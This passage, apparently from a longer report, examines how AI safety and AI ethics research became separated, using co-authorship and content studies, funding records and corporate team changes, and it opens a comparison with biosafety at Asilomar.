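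The French president, Emmanuel Macron, acted more publicly, hosting the meeting on 9 November 2026 at which the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security was agreed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as first signatories, and invites others to join. The next day's list, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of governments to nine, and has nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

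The English title puts "safety" and "security" side by side, but the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) uses *sécurité* for both. Chinese also has a single word for them, *ānquán*, as the Center for AI Policy pointed out. A distinction that matters a great deal to English-speaking engineers may therefore disappear when diplomats translate it.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It would pay particular attention to misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to risks from autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". Developers agreed to maintain ways to shut down their models, even during training, and governments agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

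The declaration does not mention bias or discrimination. The signatories affirmed that everyone involved in AI is accountable for their part, but their discussion of legal responsibility to people who are harmed refers to "large-scale damages". Three years after Harris asked for the full spectrum, the declaration covers hostile use and loss of control but omits the harms in her three examples. Its use of "safety and security" covers roughly what people who fear catastrophe had wanted "safety" to mean.

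The promises are also loose. Companies will support independent testing "where appropriate", and the signatories set no common limit on acceptable risk. The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

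## What publication records show about the separation

A government can change what counts as "safety" by announcement, but researchers divide a subject mostly through whom they work with and what they write about. Accounts of how far AI safety and AI ethics researchers have separated differ widely. Scott Aaronson had heard that the two communities despise each other, whereas Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas described them as overlapping. Both accounts are based on impressions, which publication records can partly check.

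### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three are specialised (FAccT and AIES in ethics, SaTML in security). They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that contained a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

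Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. There were 2,874 purely safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 purely ethics papers (a score of 0) and only 609 mixed papers (anything in between). Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way, across all their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors, and linked each pair who had written a paper together.

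Homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group, was 83.1% among these authors. Roytburg and Miller take this to mean that more than four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

That cannot be right as it stands, because 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller do not explain how the 83.1% counts these 2,328 people, but their other figures show that it does not treat them as a third group. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. Let *c* be the share of all links that join a safety author to an ethics author. The links within safety are then (0.735/0.265)*c*, or 2.77*c*, and those within ethics are (0.682/0.318)*c*, or 2.14*c*. If there are no other links, 2.77*c* + 2.14*c* + *c* = 1. So *c* is about 0.169, and the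 links within the two fields add up to 0.831, which matches the published figure.

Roytburg and Miller also cannot have left the mixed authors out, because homophily would then have been 100%. A paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written one together. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put each mixed author on one side, presumably the side with more of that person's keywords. Someone with eleven safety keywords and nine ethics keywords would count as a safety researcher, and a paper she wrote with someone who had nine safety keywords and eleven ethics keywords would count as crossing the divide.

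The 83.1% therefore shows that most co-authors lean the same way, not that most of them stay in one field. It is still well above the 51% or so of links that would have joined people on the same side if the same authors had paired up at random (a rough calculation from the published percentages, not a figure from the study). Roytburg and Miller also compared the result with randomised networks and found the difference statistically significant.

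However, the method itself produces some of that difference, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. Two people who publish only together will get identical scores whatever their papers are about. Comparing the network with a randomly labelled one does not correct for this, because random labels have no connection with what anyone wrote. A cleaner test would label each pair of coauthors using only the papers they wrote without each other.

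Roytburg and Miller built a second network linking papers that had an author in common. Homophily was lower there, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper led to another safety paper, while the rest led to ethics papers. Prolific authors strongly influence this figure, because someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. But it suggests that many of the most prolific authors have published on both sides.

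### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields is extremely fragile and depends on a few individuals. For pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, they found the shortest chain of people linking the two, each of whom had written with the next. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of these chains.

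A few people dominate most networks of co-authors, so Roytburg and Miller calculated two baselines to judge whether this dependence was unusually heavy. In one, they kept the network as it was and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were.

| Share of cross-field paths that run through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Co-authors randomised |
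|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, once the 100 best-connected authors are gone | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| The top 5%, once the 200 best-connected authors are gone | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Once the labels are shuffled, "safety" and "ethics" are just two arbitrary sets of people, yet the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths between them. Only about five of the 58 percentage points have anything to do with the fields. The rest arises because a few AI researchers have a great many co-authors, so that paths between almost any two groups run through them. The difference from shuffled labels is statistically significant, but it is small. (The study's abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

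When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell to 0.0%. This figure is a share of the paths that remain, not a count of them, and it was also 0.0% in both baselines. After the removal, the top 5% still carried 81.8% of the paths between the fields, so some paths must have remained. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, misread the 0.0% as meaning that the connection between the communities "drops to zero".

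Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the actual network than in the baselines. Their figures support this only for the top 1%, and only for the first 50 removals. Over 200 removals, the top 5%'s share fell by 37 points in the actual network and by 39 with shuffled labels. On this measure, the link between safety and ethics is no more fragile than the link between groups formed by shuffling the labels on the same authors. To show fragility, one would have to count how many cross-field pairs lose every path as the central authors are removed.

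The share of authors who can reach each other through the network is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. Shuffling leaves the network's shape unchanged, so the gap reflects the fields. About a fifth of the connections expected by chance are missing. The separation is real but moderate, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities have nothing to do with each other.

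Safety research itself also seems to depend on a few well-connected people. *What Holds AI Safety Together*, a forum post by social science doctoral students, maps the network of people who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of them had more than one affiliation across those papers, but this group made up over 60% of the quarter who lay on the most paths between others in the network. The students chose the papers by hand, mainly from what practitioners regard as the canon, and commenters objected that the sample was too small and selective. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Even so, the post gives some reason to doubt that dependence on a few people is unique to the border between the fields.

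Roytburg and Miller's exclusions could matter more than any of these calculations. They left out preprints, journals and industry reports, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and many also appear as conference papers. But safety researchers who never submit to conferences are probably among those with the fewest ties to ethics, so the study may understate the separation. It may also overstate the separation, because people can read and use each other's work without writing together. They chose co-authorship over citations because a citation is an ambiguous sign of influence, and they accept that their results measure social and institutional separation rather than the exchange of ideas.

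### How often papers address the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the content of papers instead. They collected 3,555 papers, roughly half from each field. They took the ethics half from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for the other half they combined 383 papers from an earlier review with papers from individual researchers and from 35 labs and other sources, including OpenAI, Redwood Research and MIRI.

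A paper's field in this study therefore depends on where it appeared or who produced it, not on its subject. AIES has invited papers on value alignment since it began, so some of its papers could equally count as safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, is in the ethics half because AIES published it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place each paper on two scales, engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, whether or not it agrees with them. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Combining high and low values on the two scales gives four modes.

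| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement (95.4% of papers) | Compartmentalised coexistence (72 papers) |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation (32 papers) | Critical bridging (59 papers) |

Radical confrontation papers attack the other field's way of seeing the problem. Compartmentalised coexistence papers present both fields' concerns without discussing where they conflict. Critical bridging papers discuss the conflicts and look for problems that both fields could work on.

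OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the papers from 1 to 4 on each scale, with anything below 3 counting as low. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of the papers: the 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 chosen at random from those it had called disengaged. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not high. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons justified. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

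The three rarer modes total only 163 papers, so even a low error rate among the disengaged papers would matter. If the model had missed substantial engagement in 2% of those papers, about 67 more papers would belong in the rarer modes, raising their total to 230.

### Silence and refusal

Readers could conclude from the 95.4% figure that nearly everyone is ignoring the other side on purpose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh encourage this reading by defining disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to take up the tensions between the fields, often in the name of neutrality. Their example is people who deflect hard questions by calling for a focus on technical work.

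The instructions to the model include no test for whether a paper's authors refused to engage with the other field. A paper gets the lowest engagement score, 1, if it never addresses the other field as a field, and a passing mention earns only a 2. If a paper on training an image classifier with some wrong labels doesn't mention ethics because its authors have no reason to, it scores 1 on both scales and counts as disengaged. So does a paper on hiring bias that never mentions superintelligence, though neither omission is a refusal to engage. The 95.4% figure is a fair estimate of the share of papers with no substantial discussion of the other field, but the share whose authors deliberately avoid such discussion is unknown and could be much lower.

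The study also lacks a baseline like the one Roytburg and Miller calculated. Most papers in any specialised field address a narrow problem and don't discuss the outlook of neighbouring fields. Without the same scores for, say, computer security and cryptography, nobody can tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Another 21% of ethics papers and 34% of safety papers refer to it but still count as disengaged. Safety papers therefore mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, though usually without discussing it in depth.

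Few papers are openly hostile to the other field. Radical confrontation appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about six). The difference is statistically significant and fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet came mainly from ethics. One ethics argument of this kind is that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Some of the difference may reflect where each side argues. FAccT and AIES publish a good deal of social criticism, while a safety researcher who wants to attack AI ethics is more likely to do so in a blog post, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not collect blog posts. The low rates also give little support to Aaronson's remark that the two sides "despise each other", though researchers may feel contempt that they don't express in papers.

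### Where the subjects meet

Ethics and safety papers can share a subject without discussing each other's fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up separate lists of risks and remedies for each field, and labelled every paper with categories from both. Among the disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists. A language model did this labelling too, and nobody checked it independently.

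| Shared subject | Typical question in ethics | Typical question in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's output | Can a person act on the explanation of a decision? | Can engineers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Tests and benchmarks | Are the results fair across groups? | Do the tests reveal misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Changes in the data after training | Does the model become less fair? | Does the model become less accurate? |
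| Openly released models | Who is liable and accountable? | Who could misuse them? |
| Human values | How can systems reflect diverse values? | How can a system learn what people prefer? |

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one side. Terms for racial disparity, injustice and recourse (a person's ability to challenge a decision or change its outcome) appeared only in the ethics papers, while terms for catastrophic risk and backdoors appeared only in the safety papers. Methods divide similarly. Designing systems with the people they affect is almost absent from safety research, and analysing the circuits inside a model is mostly absent from ethics research.

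The 59 bridging papers often concern values. Roughly 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with reward modelling, which means training a model to score outputs as people would. Among disengaged papers, each topic accounted for about 10%. A typical bridging paper discusses a safety method such as reward modelling and whose values it should teach. The confrontational papers also discuss values, but express doubt that contested values can be combined into a single target.

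None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness and resistance to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. At that rate, about twelve bridging papers would have done so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh infer that the fields almost never integrate technical work on robustness.

The scoring instructions may have produced part of this result. Under them, showing how a technical property leads to a harm "is not enough by itself" to count as integration, and their example was a lack of robustness that leads to discrimination. A paper might show that a face recognition system fails on dark-skinned people because its training data contained too few of them, and then fix the fault. That work would join a central problem of the 2016 accidents agenda to a central concern of FAccT, but the model would probably have scored it low on integration unless the paper also presented these as the concerns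 of two fields. The zero shows that papers about the relationship between the fields do not deal with robustness, but other papers may still address robustness and fairness together.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sort the arguments of the 163 papers in the rarer modes into 15 themes. They found no significant difference in how often papers in the three modes took up 14 of the themes. The exception was how openly to share research and models. With groups as small as 32 papers, only a large difference would have shown up. The most common theme was that claims about safety need better evidence, which appeared in about three-quarters of the papers from each field. Papers from both fields raised much the same complaint about whether tests are valid. Ethics papers objected that benchmarks do not define what they measure, and a safety paper found that tools for detecting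 whether a model represents a sentence as true might be picking up the word "not" instead.

Across all 163 papers, only 1.36% of the stances the model recorded rejected a risk or a remedy outright, while 26% accepted one with conditions and 71% endorsed one. Even a paper that attacks the other field thus seems to devote most of its length to what its authors support.

### How much safety research concerns extinction

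The separation would look different if safety research were mostly about extinction, as many of its critics and some of its supporters assume. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested that assumption in *AI Safety for Everyone*, the earlier review that supplied the 383 safety papers. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added papers by following references to and from eleven influential works. From a total of about 2,800, they removed papers that did not focus on AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383.

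They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest concerned noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included proofs about machines that tamper with their own rewards and "some papers" directly on existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. She argues from this that AI safety is the latest branch of a long tradition of safety engineering and that lawmakers should treat it as one.

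The search terms favour that conclusion. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and engineering, and it brings in work on classifiers such as random forests by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The two reviewers required each paper to state a need for safe AI, but they used their own judgement to decide whether it did. The terms also included "AGI" and "artificial superintelligence", but the search would have missed a philosopher's paper on extinction if it used no word from the "safe", "robust" or "align" families. Bareis and colleagues, who set out to study existential risk itself, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers.

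Leaving out most preprints and all forum posts has a larger effect, because much of the discussion of extinction takes place in them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central places for discussing safety in some communities, and that a complete study would analyse them. As an invented example, if 10 of 400 journal papers and 300 of 600 forum posts dealt with extinction, the share would be 2.5% in the journals and 31% overall. Nobody has made the real count, and any combined figure would depend on how posts were weighted against papers, since the two are not equivalent.

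The review therefore supports the claim that most peer-reviewed research published under the name of safety up to late 2023 concerns ordinary failures of existing systems. This counts against equating the whole field with fear of extinction. It is weaker evidence about what self-described AI safety researchers care about, since a paper's subject may not reveal its authors' motive. For example, a reviewer sorting by content would have filed "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" under robustness, monitoring and alignment, even though its authors had limited their discussion of existential risk to suit academic readers.

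## How funders and employers shaped the fields

Funders and employers usually have a view of what AI safety or AI ethics should include, so their money may explain some of the separation visible in publication records. They could have created the division by paying for two kinds of work, or widened a gap that already existed. Researchers with different training may also have formed separate groups first and found backers afterwards.

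### A community traced from its grants

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues used Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture to study AI safety in a 2024 *First Monday* paper. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, announced it alongside a second study, on the working practices of alignment researchers. Ahmed says in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They looked at who was doing safety work, what those people had studied and how newcomers joined.

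The paper mainly argues that the community's forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions sustain one another. In its opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers posted to the same forums. The forums have thus helped to recruit an employee for the company and a reader for the papers. A forecast that superintelligence is close would give such a person a reason to hurry, and a prize competition might pay for their first research.

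Career advice also affects where the line between safety and ethics falls. 80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by how neglected they are, and its early message, as Ahmed recalls it, was that everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. Someone who accepts that reasoning has a reason to leave work on discrimination to others, even if they think it is important.

Funding also brought in people from outside the community. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. Ahmed says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it. She and her colleagues also found forum posts advising people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. She would like researchers to disclose such links, as they do with tobacco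 industry funding.

The study is better at describing this community than at explaining why it separated from AI ethics. Ahmed and colleagues began with a list of grants, so they were likely to find that grants mattered. They also chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, though it too has foundations, fellowships and a shared reading list. The paper appeared in a special issue whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix this was because reviewers elsewhere had objected to papers that described power as a problem.

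FTX's collapse in November 2022 was a rough test of how much the community depended on one donor. The Future Fund closed, and Ahmed asked her co-authors why their study would matter if the whole community had dissolved a year later. The community grew instead, which is evidence against the idea that Bankman-Fried's money was holding it together. But other donors remained, and the release of ChatGPT that same month may also have contributed to the growth.

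### Replies from the field

Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, cites Ahmed and colleagues but thinks the AI safety community is too varied to dismiss as insular. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he points to members in many countries and professions, including people who would lose money under strict AI regulation. His definition makes this variety easy to find. He compares the community to modelling clay that takes the shape of whoever held it last, and he counts in its favour people who merely share some of its doubts. Frazier was a fellow of Tarbell, a journalism programme that one of the main safety funders supports.

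Interviews give firmer evidence of disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 conversations with safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to it than expected. This weakens the idea that the community has a single doctrine. It weakens Ahmed and colleagues' claim less, because people can share forums, funders and standards of evidence while disagreeing about strategy.

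Another reply is that safety needs some research habits of its own, whoever pays for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers must show that it will not do something, even under attack. But Navaie also coded ten alignment papers and found that, although nine seriously discussed their own limitations, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

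Some funders accept much of Ahmed's description and approve of what it describes. Asya, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Asya's team funds training programmes, campus groups, workshops and career advice. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four greatest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing.

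Those figures are good evidence that paid recruitment works on the people it reaches. But the team surveyed only people who had joined or were close to joining, so the figures cannot show what those people would have done otherwise. Someone who came to AI safety through a campus group might instead have gone into AI ethics, or into an unrelated field such as banking.

### What the grants were for

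The first large grant competition in AI safety was open to a broad range of projects. Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, after leading AI researchers had signed its open letter. The institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) opened the competition to "any project that focuses on making AI more robust and/or beneficial". Its sample topics mostly matched the research priorities published with the letter, so they again omitted discrimination, though a project on it could have been eligible. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

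The institute narrowed this by giving priority to applicants whose work could, either directly or as a first step, keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". It also wanted to pay for research too speculative or unfashionable for ordinary funders, and warned that projects that suited its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of computer science.

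The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes projects on superintelligence at MIRI, AI systems that explain their decisions, human control of weapons and the economic effects of AI. The winners included Francesca Rossi, who helped found AIES three years later.

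Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this money and had a narrower idea of the field. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) picks out 13 projects as especially useful for the field's growth or promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Open Philanthropy said it probably would not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, though it had not evaluated them in depth. It had also grown more worried about researchers who described their existing work as safety to win a grant, "rather than attempting to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability".

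That worry suggests that funding has limited influence, because a grant can quickly change a project's title while the researcher may go on doing the same work. Some of the growth in "AI safety" after 2015 may therefore have been wider use of the name.

The people who made funding decisions were often researchers themselves, so funders' and researchers' definitions of safety sometimes matched because the same people had written both. Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the 2015 research priorities, helped run the competition and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the review panel a year before he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round; ten did, and four of those won grants. Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the priorities, pressed for similar language in an NSF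 funding call.

Philanthropists interested in ethics set up their own fund in January 2017. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began with $27 million from backers including the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. It gave leading roles to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and aimed to bring social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others into decisions about AI that engineers had mostly made alone. Its subjects included fair and accountable systems, ethical design and the public interest.

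In 2024 Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that practical work on fairness and democracy lacked the money and coherence of the movements behind AI safety. He doubted that a rival agenda would ever be as well funded. In October 2025 ten foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. They planned to spend it on democracy, education, culture, work and security, to give people more say over how AI develops.

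The NSF has run a programme in each field, both with outside partners. It called for computational research on fairness, including transparency, accountability and the reduction of harmful bias, in a programme with Amazon. It later worked with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures, to solicit ways of designing learning systems that engineers could show, with high confidence, to be safe even in extreme conditions.

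| Start | Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute grants | About $7 million awarded | AI that is robust or beneficial, with priority for far more capable systems |
| 2017 | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million at launch | Ethics, accountability and the public interest |
| 2019 | NSF and Amazon | Up to $20 million planned | Fairness in AI |
| 2023 | NSF and Open Philanthropy | Up to $20 million planned | Safe learning systems |
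| 2024 | Coefficient Giving's recent grants | Over $205 million by late 2025 | "Navigating transformative AI" |
| 2025 | Humanity AI | $500 million pledged over five years | AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security |

Adding up each side of this table would give a misleading total. Humanity AI's figure is money pledged for the future, whereas Coefficient's, reported by Transformer, is money already committed since January 2024. Open Philanthropy's money is included in both the 2015 total and the NSF programme. The purposes also differ. Some of Humanity AI's money will go to schools and the arts, and an education project may involve no research on preventing harm.

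Even one funder's figures are hard to reconcile. Asya reports that the capacity-building team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025, but that team also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much of its spending falls within Transformer's $205 million. The table also omits company spending, which is probably the largest item.

Some narrower comparisons are more reliable. The 2017 ethics fund was nearly four times as large as the institute's 2015 awards, so ethics did not always receive less money. But Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI alone in 2017. The NSF planned the same sum for fairness as for safety, and it funded fairness first. If Humanity AI's backers spend the same amount each year, they will give $100 million a year, less than Asya's team gave in 2025.

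The donors do not fall into separate safety and ethics camps either. Hoffman backed OpenAI at its founding and later the 2017 ethics fund. Technology fortunes paid for much of the work on both sides, and Amazon sells the kinds of systems that fairness researchers audit. Critics who distrust safety research because of who funds it would have to question some fairness research on the same grounds.

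### Teams inside companies

AI companies often placed the two subjects in different departments. DeepMind opened an ethics and society unit in 2017, separate from its technical safety researchers. Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed planned products against the company's published principles. Microsoft and Meta had similarly named teams. Since 2023, companies have broken up or moved many of these groups, along with several that worked on alignment and the risks of more capable AI.

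| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off its Ethics and Society team but kept an Office of Responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI |
| Early 2024 | Google | Moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation team into Trust and Safety |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved the Superalignment team, which studied how to control superhuman AI |
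| October 2024 | OpenAI | Closed the AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for very capable AI |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Disbanded its small Mission Alignment team and reassigned the staff |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Joined its teams on societal impacts, economics and dangerous capabilities in one institute |

Ethics teams took the earlier losses, as Gebru and Mitchell's departures from Google had foreshadowed. But OpenAI later closed its Superalignment safety team, only ten months after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained that products had taken priority over safety. The closure suggests that companies did not simply prefer safety to ethics. Both kinds of team can ask a company to delay a launch or spend money without a quick return, so commercial pressure would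 count against either.

A Google spokesman told *Wired* that 90% of the team had moved to trust and safety, a figure Albergotti repeated, but it does not establish whether their work changed. Trust and safety staff usually deal with abuse of products, such as fraud or threats, once people are using them. A reviewer who had asked in the old team whether Google should sell software for screening job applicants might keep asking that question in the new department, with more authority to act on the answer, or might spend the day removing fraudulent job adverts.

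Closing a team does not necessarily end its research either. Meta and OpenAI moved many of the team members to other groups, and OpenAI has continued to publish work on alignment. Measuring how much research was cut would require staff numbers for each subject before and after, computing budgets, and some record of when staff could stop a product. Companies rarely publish any of these. Anthropic's reorganisation is the clearest merger in the table, because it put people who study AI's effects on society beside people who test whether models could help attackers. It left alignment research elsewhere in the company.

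Employers also influence the fields through the jobs they offer. According to Transformer, a typical doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, and many researchers believe they need to work in industry to study the best models. Ahmed noticed that the 80,000 Hours job board directed people concerned about existential risk to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government. A person could thus train in a programme funded by a safety donor and then do similar work at a company for much more money.

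Employers may be unsure what they are hiring for. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, examines job adverts for safety positions and finds that organisations describe the ideal candidate while the work remains undefined. It calls AI safety a "space between fields", where universities, companies, charities and governments trade people and money. That ambiguity gives employers considerable power to define the work, because new hires will learn what safety means partly from what their managers ask for.

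### Whether money came first

The grants in the table probably did not create the division, because work on both sides predates them. Yudkowsky had founded MIRI by about 2000, Yampolskiy was contrasting safety engineering with machine ethics in 2013, and fairness researchers held their first workshop in December 2014. The Future of Life Institute made its awards in July 2015, and the ethics fund came later. Earlier donors had kept MIRI going, so funding may have mattered before any of these programmes existed. But the first big competition funded law, economics and control together, so it is unlikely to have started the division.

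Training partly explains the divide between the fields. Ahmed found that recruits to safety came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Law and the social sciences, which are prominent at FAccT, did not stand out. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, adds that university researchers had become wary of predictions after the "AI winters", when earlier researchers' excessive promises damaged the field's reputation. People who wanted to work on superintelligence therefore had reason to look outside universities for colleagues and money.

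Discipline cannot fully explain the divide, though. Moritz Hardt, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru all trained in computing or engineering and worked on fairness, so the divide also exists within computer science. The wariness described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* separates academics from forecasters better than it separates ethics from safety. An academic who proves that a classifier is robust may be just as sceptical of superintelligence as one who audits it for bias.

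The evidence best fits the view that funders reinforced an existing difference between the fields. Open Philanthropy preferred technical work on control in 2017, and its successor later paid for courses, campus groups and workshops that introduce students to safety before they have chosen a speciality. Foundations on the ethics side brought in lawyers and social scientists. Even the NSF, which funded both subjects, used separate calls for proposals. A researcher who found that a face recognition system failed on dark-skinned people could have presented the fault to one programme as unfairness and to the other as a lack of robustness. Her choice would then have influenced which reviewers she met, which students she hired and where she published.

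The 2015 competition offers a way to test whether grants changed researchers' careers. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, and more than 250 applicants received nothing. If the marginal winners later published mainly in safety while similar applicants who narrowly missed out moved into other subjects, the grants probably changed careers. If both groups carried on much as before, researchers had largely chosen their fields already. Eight projects are too few to settle the question, but the records of later competitions could, because they include many more applicants close to the cut-off.

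## The comparison with biosafety and bioethics

The fields of AI safety, ethics and security are too young to show what such a division does over several decades, but biology has a longer record. Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have handled similar questions under three names. Biosafety means preventing accidental release or exposure, biosecurity means preventing theft and hostile use, and bioethics means judging what is right to do in biology and medicine. In the United States, the biosafety rules for genetic engineering grew out of a February 1975 conference at Asilomar, on the California coast.

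### Who set the agenda at Asilomar

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put such DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some feared that a harmless bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and then escape. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed the moratorium.

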